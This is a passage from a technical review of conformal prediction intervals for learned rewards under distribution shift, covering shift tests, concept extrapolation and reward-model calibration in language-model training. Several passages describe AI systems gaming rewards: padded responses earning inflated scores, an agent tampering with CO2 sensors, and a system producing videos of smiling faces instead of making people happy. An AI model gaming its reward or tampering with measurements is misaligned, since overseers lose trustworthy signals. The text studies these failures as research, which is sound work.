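These are the minimum numbers of labels that make the thresholds finite, and getting smaller prediction sets takes more labels. With 57 labels for a class, the threshold is the largest of their scores, which covers about 98% of the class on average and makes the sets larger than necessary. To keep the coverage of all 10 classes between 90% and 95%, the simple bound of Han and colleagues requires about 4,800 labels per class. That bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives a number closer to 850.

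In general, keeping every threshold within ε of its ideal value takes on the order of K × log K / ε² labels in total, where K is the number of classes. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels. The log K factor comes from requiring accuracy for all classes at once. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case, even with complete knowledge of the source and unlimited unlabelled target inputs.

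The totals also assume that a team can request labelled examples of a particular class. If it labels target cases at random, it needs about 5,700 labels to get 57 examples of a class that makes up 1% of the target. Han and colleagues ran a simulation with 345 classes, in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew labels at random, averaging 91 per class, and about 59% of the classes still had infinite thresholds.

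Thresholds set from a few target labels can give worse coverage than thresholds set from many source labels. On the action-recognition data with new people, Han and colleagues measured average coverage among the weakest tenth of the 60 classes. Source thresholds based on about 334 examples per class reached 79.3%, while ordinary thresholds based on 19 target labels per class reached 75.7%. The target thresholds overtook the source thresholds at about 42 labels per class, or roughly 2,500 in total. The audit would need still more labels to provide its confidence guarantee with sets of similar size to those from ordinary recalibration. With 79 labels per class, its sets were 4.4 times as large, and with 149 they were still more than twice as large.

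### What a test can detect

A test that uses only inputs can't show whether the relation between inputs and rewards has changed. If P(Y|X) changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the test raises an alarm no more often than it would without the change. If the inputs change too, the test may detect that, but it can't show whether P(Y|X) has also changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that tests for covariate shift assume a stable relation, and that teams typically can't verify this assumption without testing it explicitly.

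Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a test for teams with labelled cases from both source and target. It trains two classifiers to predict which dataset a case came from, one using only the input and the other using both the input and the label. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, the label adds nothing to the prediction once the input is known, however large the covariate shift. The test therefore measures how much the label improves predictions on held-out cases.

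Oda swapped two easily confused classes in part of a standard dataset, affecting 22% of cases. The inputs were unchanged, so every input monitor missed the swap, but the two classifiers detected it, with a result nine standard errors from zero. The method has less power when source and target inputs barely overlap, because the input alone then shows which dataset a case came from and the label adds little. Oda treats a low reading in that case as inconclusive. The method can also miss small differences. On a set of images labelled by many people, it detected random corruption of 10% of the labels, but not the real differences between groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones.

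A changed relation affects weighted conformal prediction only if it changes the scores. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, compares two estimates of the distribution of target scores, one from the weighted calibration scores and one from a small labelled target sample. If P(Y|X) is stable and the likelihood ratio is correct, the two should agree apart from sampling error. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, scaled for sample size.

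If the errors on task B double in the two-task example, the largest gap is 40 percentage points. With a very large calibration set, about 30 target labels would be enough to detect it at least 95% of the time. A 10% increase in the errors would lower large-sample coverage from 90% to about 84%, but it is much harder to detect because the largest gap is only 7 points. The test would need about 350 target labels to bring its critical value down to 7 points at a 5% false-alarm rate.

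An alarm shows that the relation has changed or that the weights are wrong, but not which. As Pournaderi points out, either problem may be present even without an alarm, because some changes in the labels leave the distribution of the scores unchanged. The earlier reversal of the errors on task B is one such change, and it would still matter to anyone relying on the reward model's predictions.

### Monitoring a stream of labelled cases

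If labels arrive continuously, a team can test for a change after every case. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes a way to do this in which an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A large capital is therefore strong evidence of a change, however often the team has checked.

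Vovk's test compares each new case only with earlier cases that have the same label. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, the test's capital reached about 10¹⁰. It started climbing in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. However, Vovk defines concept shift as a change in P(X|Y), not in P(Y|X). A switch from photographs to cartoons, which is a covariate shift, would therefore also trigger the test.

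*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to test the assumptions behind weighted conformal prediction. For each new labelled case, the method computes p, the weighted share of scores at least as large as the new score, counting the new case itself and breaking ties at random. If the relation is stable and the weights are correct, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects large errors can place a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, a factor that averages 1 when the assumptions hold. If new errors are so large that p is 0.1 each time, the capital grows by 40% per case and exceeds 100 times its starting value after 14 cases.

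A second gambler bets only on changes in the inputs. Prinster and colleagues diagnose a concept shift if only the first gambler raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct if both do. But a concept shift that arrives with new inputs could also set off both alarms. A new kind of situation may well change both the inputs and their relation to rewards, so the diagnosis is least reliable in the case that matters most for learned rewards.

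On three datasets with simulated concept shifts, the method of Prinster and colleagues took an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases after the change to raise an alarm. An earlier method that tracks how often the sets miss the label took 537 to 803. Both took many more labels than the 29 needed to set a new threshold for average coverage. If the new relation is stable, a team that already labels target cases regularly may do better to recalibrate on recent ones than to wait for an alarm.

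## Is extending a reward to novel situations covariate shift or concept shift?

It is tempting to say that a learned reward fails in novel situations because of concept shift. On this view, the old relation between situations and rewards stops holding, so no reweighting of old cases can help. Whether this is right depends on how much of the situation the inputs describe, and on whether the reward has a settled value there at all. There are three possibilities:

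- The true reward is a fixed function of the complete situation, and the calibration data contain nothing like the new one. This is covariate shift without overlap.
- The reward model sees only part of the situation, and the part it can't see has changed. This is concept shift.
- The concept behind the reward has no settled meaning in the new situation. Then there is no true label for an interval to cover.

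Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems should extend human concepts, described a useful test case in the podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI system learns from videos of happy and sad people, with higher rewards for the happy ones. Its developers want it to make people happy, but the goal "make videos of happy people" also fits the training data perfectly. A very capable system might therefore fill the universe with such videos.

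As an illustration, suppose each input is a scene with smiling faces. The scene deserves a reward of 1 if the faces belong to real people and 0 if they are on a screen. In training, 99% of scenes show real people and 1% show videos. In deployment, the system produces more videos because that is easier than making people happy, and the share of scenes with real people drops to 30%.

### A fixed reward and missing data

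Suppose the inputs are complete descriptions, including whether the faces are on a screen. A video deserves a reward of 0 both during training and now. P(Y|X) is therefore the same in source and target, and only the mix of scenes has changed.

The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3, for scenes with real people and 0.70/0.01 = 70 for videos. A ratio of 70 is large but finite. Out of 1,000 calibration scenes, about 10 would be videos, and they would carry 70% of the weight, so the effective sample size would be only about 20. A finite threshold for a new video at the 90% level requires about 9 × 70 = 630 calibration scenes. With that many, a reward model that has learned to tell people from screens can return the right single value for each scene.

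If training contained no videos, the ratio is infinite and every video gets the prediction set {0, 1}. The relation between scenes and rewards hasn't changed, but there is no data on how it applies to videos. Labelling some videos would fix the problem permanently, as long as the true reward doesn't change.

Some theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback treats reward error in the same way. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's estimated average reward using two quantities. One is the reward model's error on its own training distribution, and the other is a coefficient for how far the policy's outputs have moved away from that distribution. A bound of this type follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

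error in average reward ≤ √(source average of w²) × root-mean-square error on the source.

A reward model that uses only smiles and gives every smiling scene 0.99 has a low root-mean-square error in training, about 0.1. The source average of w² is 49, so the bound is √49 × 0.1 = 0.7. The model overstates the average reward in deployment by 0.69, so the bound is almost exact. The paper assumes overlap, so there is no bound without any training videos.

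This account fits unfamiliar situations that have a clear answer. If the reward is 1 for a valid mathematical proof and 0 for an invalid one, a proof in a field new to the reward model is still either valid or invalid, and its validity depends only on the problem and the text.

The claim that the relation "hasn't changed" is hard to justify in a region with no source data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a probability distribution determines its conditional probabilities only for inputs that occur under it. If P never produces a video, we can set P(Y|video) to anything we like without altering P, so the difference between P(Y|video) and Q(Y|video) is undefined and can't be estimated. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares label relations only on inputs that occur in both distributions.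 The claim that a fixed reward covers the new situation may be very reasonable, as it is for proofs, but support for it has to come from outside the calibration set.

Chen and Xia propose a different measure of concept shift that is defined even without overlap. They use entropic optimal transport to pair source inputs with target inputs, which keeps the average distance within pairs small and adds a penalty that makes the best pairing unique. The concept shift is then the average distance between the label distributions of the two inputs in a pair. Each input is paired with itself, and the measure reduces to the usual one, when both distributions have the same inputs, the labels are deterministic, and there is no penalty.

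In the version of the example without training videos, every source label is 1 and 70% of target labels are 0, so this measure equals 0.7 no matter how the scenes are paired. It is still about 0.69 when 1% of the training scenes are videos, even though P(Y|X) is then well defined and identical in both distributions. The measure helps bound how much a model's error can grow, as Chen and Xia intended, but it can't distinguish a changed reward from missing data. It also requires target labels.

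### A reward learned from part of the situation

No real reward model receives a complete description. Write X = (Z, U), where Z is what the model sees and U is everything else that might matter. The relation that the model can learn is an average over the part it doesn't see:

P(Y|Z) = the sum over u of P(Y|Z, u) × P(u|Z).

Suppose the true reward is fixed, so that P(Y|Z, U) is the same in source and target. Subtracting the source version of this formula from the target version gives

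Q(Y|Z) − P(Y|Z) = the sum over u of P(Y|Z, u) × (Q(u|Z) − P(u|Z)).

P(Y|Z) stays the same if U makes no difference to the label once Z is known, or if the distribution of U given Z doesn't change. Otherwise P(Y|Z) generally changes, although different changes can cancel out. There can therefore be a concept shift on the features even when the reward on complete descriptions is fixed.

In the happy-people example, Z is the smile and U is whether the faces belong to people or are on a screen. The probability that a smiling scene should be rewarded is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 in training and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30 in deployment. If smiling scenes are as common in deployment as in training, the likelihood ratio of Z is 1, so weighting has no effect. A reward model whose only input is Z will return the set {1} for every smiling scene, and the coverage of these sets will fall from 99% in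 calibration to 30% in deployment.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows formally, with an example, that a shift can stop being a covariate shift when some components of the inputs are dropped. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a starker example. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. After the shift, it starts on the right with probability 0.7, and the camera shows the wrong side. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the distribution of observations is unchanged. If the agent deserves the reward only when it is on the left, the probability that an observation of "left" deserves the reward falls from 1 to 0, and no test on the observations alone could detect this.

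The taxonomy has a separate category for changes in how rewards are generated from the same state, action and next state. The camera example doesn't belong in that category, because the reward for being on the left hasn't changed. But a reward model whose only input is the camera's output can't always distinguish the two kinds of change.

This account at least partly fits most reward models for language models. Their input is only a prompt and a response, but the rating a response deserves can also depend on whether its claims are still true, who is asking, and what that person does with the answer. For example, a correct summary of a tax rule deserves a lower rating once the rule changes, even though the text is the same.

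It also fits systems that can interfere with their own measurements. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that has to lower carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. If the system learns to interfere with the sensors, low readings no longer indicate clean air. Here the system itself changes the distribution of U. A learned reward based on Z is the same for real and fake improvements, so optimizing it favors whichever is easier to produce. The better the system gets at faking improvements, the further P(Y|Z) can fall. In the happy-people example, it could fall from 30% to 0%.

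### Richer descriptions have less overlap

The smile-only reward model's accuracy falls from 99% to 30%. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* gives a way to split such a drop into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If the input is just the smile, the inputs stay the same, so the entire 69-point drop comes from the changed relation. If the input also records whether there is a screen, the model's accuracy on each kind of scene stays the same, so the entire drop comes from the changed inputs. Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the input.

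A richer description of the inputs makes a stable relation between inputs and rewards more believable, but it also makes new inputs look less like old ones, so the richest description available isn't always the best choice.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analyse this tension in causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't. The comparison requires that people with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same distribution of outcomes in either group, and that every kind of person could be in either group. These correspond to a stable P(Y|X) and to overlap. Recording more characteristics usually makes the stable relation more plausible, but it also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment. (There are exceptions. The textbook *A First Course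 in Causal Inference* (2023), which repeats the argument, sets aside a known case in which recording an extra variable creates a bias.)

D'Amour and colleagues show how demanding overlap becomes with many features. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no input is more than nine times as common in one as in the other. If there are p uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, their averages in the two groups can differ by at most

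2.67/√p

on average across the features. With 100 features, the typical difference can be no more than 0.27 standard deviations. With 10,000 features it can be no more than 0.027, so the groups have to be nearly identical in almost every respect. The same condition implies that no classifier, however good, can tell the groups apart more than 90% of the time. If a classifier can reliably recognise novel situations as novel, then, the likelihood ratio has no modest upper limit.

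Many small differences between the source and target can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. If independent yes-or-no features each have a 50% chance of being present in the source and a 60% chance in the target, each feature divides the effective sample size by 1.04, a reduction of only about 4%. But 100 such features divide it by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 1,000 calibration cases are equivalent to about 20. With 200 features, the factor is about 2,550, which is more than the number of cases.

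A complete description of each situation would leave no overlap between training and deployment cases. Filan raised a version of this problem with Armstrong, pointing out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer today than ever before, so every situation is new in at least that respect. If the inputs include the blockchain's length, or the date, every deployed case has an infinite likelihood ratio.

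The table shows how the happy-people example depends on the description. Except in the first row, the reward model has learned to use the extra information as far as its training data allow.

| What the model sees | Videos in training | Does P(Y given X) change? | Largest likelihood ratio | Sets for smiling scenes in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1% | Yes, from 0.99 to 0.30 | 1 | {1} for every scene, right 30% of the time |
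| Smile, people or screen | 1% | No | 70 | The right single value, given about 630 calibration scenes |
| Smile, people or screen | None | No, if the true reward is fixed | Infinite | {0, 1} for every video |
| Smile, people or screen, date | 1% | No, if the true reward is fixed | Infinite | {0, 1} for every scene |

Choosing features that look alike in source and target doesn't solve the problem either. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) criticises a popular family of methods that train a model to represent its inputs so that source and target have the same distribution. Matching the representations doesn't ensure that labels relate to them in the same way, and the training objective doesn't account for the information lost in matching. In the happy-people example, "smile" is a perfectly matched representation. The presence of a screen differs sharply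 between training and deployment, so a method that rewards matching would tend to discard that feature.

The ideal description is somewhere in between. The formula for Q(Y|Z) − P(Y|Z) shows that a description can safely omit anything that makes no difference to the reward once the rest is known, and anything whose distribution given the rest stays the same. If developers have recorded U, they can compare its distribution in source and target without any labels. It is harder to establish whether U matters to the reward, because that is what they don't know in a novel situation. Armstrong replied to the blockchain problem that human judgment is very clear about what is irrelevant. People readily agree that a longer blockchain doesn't change what their bank balance is worth to them, and that switching off everyone's consciousness would matter enormously. That seems right for these two examples,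 but it means the choice of features depends on human judgment as well as on data.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman approached the same difficulty from AI safety. As Franklin and colleagues explain it, they start from the idea that nearly all human concepts outside mathematics are labels for collections of features that usually occur together. *Model splintering* happens when the features stop occurring together, so that the label no longer clearly applies. If a reward depends on that label, the result is *value splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* extends the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, and *value extrapolation* does the same for a value, goal or reward. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) now uses the term "value generalisation" and argues that it is vital for AI alignment.

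Franklin and colleagues illustrate splintering with the definition of death. Before the 20th century, a stopped heart was a good definition because permanent unconsciousness and brain decay always came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, or to replace it. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors moved to a definition based on the brain, which they would have to change again if technology could rebuild brains.

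An image classifier trained on labelled photographs of huskies and lions can have the same problem on a smaller scale. It could separate the animals by species, by colour (white or brown) or by landscape, and all three rules may fit every photograph. The developers meant species, but colour is easier to learn. If the classifier learns colour, it will label a brown husky "lion".

The source labels are compatible with several different Q(Y|X), because the inputs on which the rules disagree never occur in the source. More photographs of white huskies and brown lions won't help to choose between these distributions, and neither will weighting, because the likelihood ratio is infinite for a brown husky.

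Unlabelled data can show which features don't always occur together, but not which feature the label was supposed to depend on. Armstrong gave Filan the example of images that show one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled images, both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features here, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be the basis for a rule. If the unlabelled images include a 0 above a 1, the distinction between top and bottom becomes worth making. If they include digits with mismatched left and right halves, the distinction between left and right does.

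Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI tested this by recreating an old story about a tank detector that had learned to detect sunny weather instead. They fine-tuned an image model on images of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The model separated the training images perfectly, but on unlabelled images where brightness and tanks were less correlated, it ranked many empty forests among the images most likely to show tanks. Their algorithm then used the unlabelled images to find a second rule that also fitted the training labels, and displayed the images on which the two rules disagreed most. The two most extreme images were enough to tell which rule detected tanks. The demonstration relies on a few dozen sample images rather than measured accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

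Looking at the two images matters because a person who then picks the rule about tanks is supplying target labels, even if only one or two. This is consistent with the earlier result that unlabelled inputs alone can't identify a new relation. The gain comes from reducing the possible relations to a short list, so that very few labels can identify the right one, provided it is on the list.

In the happy-people example, Armstrong is fairly optimistic that a system with a good model of the world should easily come up with the hypothesis that the training videos are about real people and their happiness. This explains the data much more naturally than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. Armstrong called this a strong belief, not a proven result.

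### Is splintering just out-of-distribution error?

Franklin and colleagues describe model splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Some readers have objected that the two are different. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will probably make mistakes when it has to classify white cats, but its features are the same as before. Splintering, as Armstrong first formalised it, occurs when a system moves from one set of features to another, as physicists did when they replaced the gas laws with a theory of moving atoms. A system could do this by reanalysing its old data, without seeing any new inputs.

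One reply is that the remedies are much the same in either case, since the system should notice the ambiguity and then be cautious or ask someone. The objectors accept this for a system that already faces the ambiguity, but say that prevention differs. Developers can keep a classifier away from white cats by controlling where they use it, but they have to change the learning system itself to prevent a harmful revision of its concepts. Armstrong told Filan that there is a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a change in our basic picture of reality.

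Conformal coverage depends on the distribution of cases and on the score function. If developers calibrate a reward model, freeze it, and give it to an agent that then revises its own concepts, coverage on any fixed distribution of situations stays the same. The revision starts to matter when it leads the agent to act differently, because this changes which situations occur. For example, an agent that has just learned the difference between people and screens could build screens, making situations that involve them more common.

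Mathematically, splintering may differ little from underspecification, where many models fit the same training data equally well. But with an ordinary prediction, such as tomorrow's rainfall, we can wait and see which model was right. Armstrong pointed out that when we extrapolate values, even the standard for a good extrapolation is a value judgment, which also has to be extrapolated.

One suggested way to avoid splintering is to define the reward only in terms of raw sensor readings and motor commands, because these remain even if the agent revises its whole picture of the world. The reward then stays well defined, but, as the carbon dioxide example shows, its value is wrong after someone tampers with the sensors.

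### When the reward has no settled value

Each example so far has had a right answer. A video isn't a happy person, and a brown husky isn't a lion. But some novel situations may not have a right answer yet.

Armstrong thinks there is no "true essence of human value". People have preferences about the situations they know or can imagine, and these preferences conflict when people try to extend them very far. A concept can have one natural successor or several. The old idea of temperature, for example, has one successor in physics, as a relation between energy and entropy, and another in the study of how warmth feels. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because there is a clear line between humans and other animals. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with different abilities and social values, what equal rights should mean would be much less obvious.

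Suppose that 40% of the scenes in a future deployment contain simulated people who behave as if they were happy, and that nobody has settled whether they count as "happy people". A reward model that uses the wider concept, which includes them, returns {1} for all these scenes. If it is right about every other scene, its coverage is 100% under the wider concept and 60% under the narrower one, which excludes them. Neither figure is the real coverage, because these scenes have no true label. A larger calibration set, the exact likelihood ratio and a complete description of every scene would not change this.

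We can always ask a panel of raters to label the scenes and calibrate on their labels, but the interval then covers only that panel's labels. Another panel, or the same panel with different instructions, could label the same scenes differently.

A moral realist, who believes that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks, would say this is a case of a fixed reward with missing data, in which the label exists but we lack access to it. Someone who isn't a realist could say the same by defining the true reward as whatever people would conclude after enough careful thought.

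The definition based on careful thought may not pick out a single answer. Armstrong listed several ways to extrapolate: relying on human feedback, relying on an idealised version of it, starting from people's specific preferences and fitting them to their general principles, or starting from the principles. Nobody knows whether these methods give the same answer, and it is hard to check even with a historical example. Armstrong sees a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, and regards this as a successful extrapolation. But the people who judge it a success grew up with the result, and it is hard to say how much of that result the original principle already implied.

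The claim that a situation has no settled reward is much stronger than the claim that something has changed, and it probably applies to far fewer situations. Most of the new inputs a language model's reward model ordinarily receives are closer to the repainted car, which is still a car, than to the simulated people.

Developers who can get a few labels from the new situation can often find out which problem they have. If the labels differ from what the reward model learned, but the difference disappears when developers compare only cases with the same value of some extra feature, such as whether there is a screen, the model was missing that feature and they can add it. If raters agree about the new cases but the calibration set has nothing similar, developers need more labels of that kind. If raters who agree on familiar cases remain divided about the new ones, even after learning every fact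 they ask for, the concept itself may be unsettled. More ratings will then measure the division more precisely but won't resolve it. Somebody has to decide what the reward should be, or choose actions that are acceptable under each candidate reward.

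## How have reward intervals for language models held up under shift?

Most tests of reward intervals for language models use test cases of the same kind as the calibration cases. Fewer tests change the questions or the responses and then compare the intervals with true labels, and their results are mixed. Coverage stayed at 93% in a synthetic task with a 90% target. It fell from 88% to 70% when a model calibrated on school mathematics was tested on graduate-level science questions, although the prediction sets in that study contain answers, not rewards.

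### Tests without a shift

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) put conformal intervals around the 1-to-5 ratings that a language model gives when it judges responses. The input X is the judge's raw scores for the five possible ratings, and the label Y is the rating that people gave. They split each dataset at random into calibration and test halves, repeated this 30 times, and measured coverage against the human ratings. Random halves are exchangeable, so the experiment doesn't test any shift.

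On 1,600 text summaries, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a coverage target of 90%, one of the better methods covered between 89.4% and 90.9% of the ratings for each of four qualities. Its intervals averaged 0.7 points wide for consistency and 2.6 for coherence, on a scale that spans only 4 points.

Results were worse on four reasoning datasets with about 200 responses each. One method covered 95% to 97% of the ratings, but its intervals averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points, close to the whole scale. Another had narrower intervals but covered only 69% to 79%. Random halves of a dataset are exchangeable whatever it contains, so coverage averaged over 30 splits should be about 90% or higher, and chance can't explain a shortfall this large. The implementation probably violated the theorem's conditions, for example by fitting and calibrating the intervals on the same cases.

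Pan and colleagues take the prompt and response as X and a numerical reward as Y. Their reward model, UARM, predicts quantiles that divide the possible rewards for a response into equally probable slices. For each number of adjacent slices, they take the narrowest block, and the nonconformity score is the smallest number whose block contains the observed reward. A response whose predicted rewards are spread out therefore gets a wide interval.

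Pan and colleagues use the interval widths in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. In their earlier example, a padded response that scores 20.0 raises the average of four responses to 9.0. The useful answer, which scores 8.0, is then below average, so training makes it less likely. UARM gives responses with wide intervals less influence, and the researchers report that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what people wanted.

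The remedy works only if intervals become wide on the responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Calibration doesn't ensure this, because the quantiles come from the original data. If the reward model scores padded responses wrongly but predicts a narrow range of rewards for them, those responses keep their influence. UARM's calibration also doesn't correct for the shift that training causes.

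### Reducing a response to a small state

Weighting could correct for that shift given an estimate of the likelihood ratio between old and new responses. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that weighting fails on full text because even the best classifiers can't estimate the ratio reliably in so many dimensions, and because the ratios can be so uneven that the prediction set includes every possible output.

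In *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the text with a small structured state Z, meant to capture what explains the judge's errors. Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), estimates the ratio on Z alone. They prove that it recovers the target coverage in terms of Z, and report that it came closer to the intended coverage than other calibration methods did when the model, the way it responds or the topic changed.

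*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) builds RoWCI into training. The method is meant to let a model learn from prompts without known answers, using a limited number of labelled prompts from elsewhere.

1. A fixed judge model reads a problem and eight responses to it, without the correct answer. It gives each response five marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. Three are for whether the answer checks out, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether the response meets the task's requirements. The other two are for how far the other responses agree with it. The five marks are the state Z, which has at most 3⁵ = 243 values.
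2. A scorer s(Z) learns to predict the reward Y from labelled responses. Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A second set of labelled responses supplies the nonconformity scores, based on the error |s(Z) − Y|. These stay the same for the rest of training.
4. At each update on unlabelled prompts, a classifier learns to tell the original states from those of fresh responses. Its odds give the estimated likelihood ratio, which the method caps at its 95th percentile.
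5. The weighted procedure turns the scores into an interval around s(Z) for each new response.
6. Training favours responses whose intervals have higher midpoints than others in the group. Comparisons that involve wide intervals count for less.

The method assumes that the source and target states overlap and that P(Y|Z) is about the same in both. Describing the data with fewer possible states makes overlap easier to achieve but leaves out more information that might matter to the reward.

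Under label shift, as in the flu example, P(Y|Z) can change even if the judge passes correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Suppose Z is a single pass/fail mark, and the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of the source answers are correct, the judge passes 72% + 6% = 78% of all answers, and 92% of those that pass are correct. If only 40% of the target answers are correct, it passes 36% + 18% = 54%, and only 67% of those are correct. A prediction set that contains only "correct" for every passing answer would cover the true label for 92% of passing answers in the source and 67% in the target.

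This matters for Range-GRPO because accuracy differs greatly between its source and target tasks. Before training, the base model solved 44% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and 17% of those in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general academic questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a related problem. Calibrating a judge once and using the result to compare several models can severely bias the comparison, and can sometimes favor the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

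*CS-WCP* (2026) simplifies the inputs differently, by sorting the judge's cases into fixed groups. The label is whether the judge is correct. Like group weighting in general, the method assumes that only the share of cases in each group changes. It takes a union of prediction sets to allow for uncertainty about the new shares, and its guarantee is slightly weaker as a result.

### Coverage in one task, accuracy in the other

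Lee and colleagues measured coverage in a synthetic task where GPT-2, a small language model, chooses one of ten words. The reward depends on the word's place in a hidden ranking that mostly puts shorter words first. X is the prompt and the chosen word, and Y is the reward, between 0.1 and 1. The state Z is a set of five features of the word, such as how common it is. The method calibrates on 100 labelled prompts, and then the policy trains on 900 unlabelled ones.

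The intervals contained 93.05% of the true rewards on the unlabelled prompts, against a target of 90%, and their average width was 0.36. Z doesn't include the word's length, which makes the task a slightly harder test than it seems. As the model learns to choose shorter words, words with the same five features may deserve higher rewards than before, which would be a concept shift.

However, the 93% is an average over all of training, including the early updates, when the policy had hardly changed. Coverage near the end could have been lower. The experiment also didn't include unweighted intervals for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the weighting helped.

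In the main experiment, which is closer to practical use, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics prompts with answers and 1,024 MMLU-Pro prompts without them. X is a problem and a response, and Y is whether the answer is correct. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the trained model averaged 56.6%. The next best method without MMLU-Pro answers averaged 52.9%, and training with all the answers gave 57.8%. The first two figures each come from a single training run, and the third comes from an earlier paper.

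These are accuracies of the trained model. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the reward intervals for MMLU-Pro responses contained the true reward, so it is unclear whether P(Y|Z) was stable enough for the intervals to be valid.

Better accuracy doesn't establish that the intervals usually contain the true reward, because training depends only on the intervals' widths and the differences between their midpoints. If every interval for a prompt were 0.3 too high, the training signal would be the same, although the intervals might rarely contain the true reward. Higher coverage also didn't mean higher accuracy on the synthetic task, where Lee and colleagues compared eight training rules using intervals constructed the same way. The rule adapted from UARM had the highest coverage, 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy, 20.4%. Range-GRPO had 93.1% coverage and the highest accuracy, 39.4%.

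Checking coverage on MMLU-Pro would have been fairly easy. In that experiment, the method divides each error by 2 × min(s, 1 − s) or 0.05, whichever is larger, where s is the scorer's prediction. Because labels are 0 or 1, the result is at most 0.5 when the prediction is closer to the true label and above 0.5 when it is closer to the wrong one. If the threshold is 0.5, each interval therefore contains only the label closer to the scorer's prediction. Coverage then equals the scorer's accuracy, which can be calculated from the correct answers included in MMLU-Pro.

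They do show the intervals for eight responses to one MMLU-Pro training prompt, and all eight contain the true label. But they chose this prompt to illustrate their training rule, so it is weak evidence about overall coverage. The calibration set's 768 responses also come from only 96 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so the set provides less information than 768 independent responses would.

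### A distance that leaves out the labels

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of coverage on real questions. They use conformal prediction to decide how many responses a model should generate for each training question. The model samples answers until its prediction set contains only one answer. X is a question and its sampled answers, and Y is the correct answer. The nonconformity score is roughly the share of samples whose answer is more common than the correct one.

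In one study, researchers trained and calibrated a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88%. They then checked its prediction sets against the correct answers to harder questions.

| Test questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Stated lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
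| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the GSM8K target as 84% at the same stage of training, so the exact figures need some caution.

Like the earlier bounds, the lower bound on coverage subtracts the total variation distance between source and target. It also subtracts a small term for the sample size. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the thresholds are robust because coverage was above the bound every time. But their theorem needs the distance between the joint distributions of questions and correct answers, and they estimated it from three features of the questions: how often the model solves them, how much its responses vary in length, and how much the wording overlaps with the calibration questions.

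The distance between summaries can't exceed the distance between the full distributions, and it can be much smaller. School problems and graduate science questions are easy to tell apart, so the distance between their full distributions is probably close to 1, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

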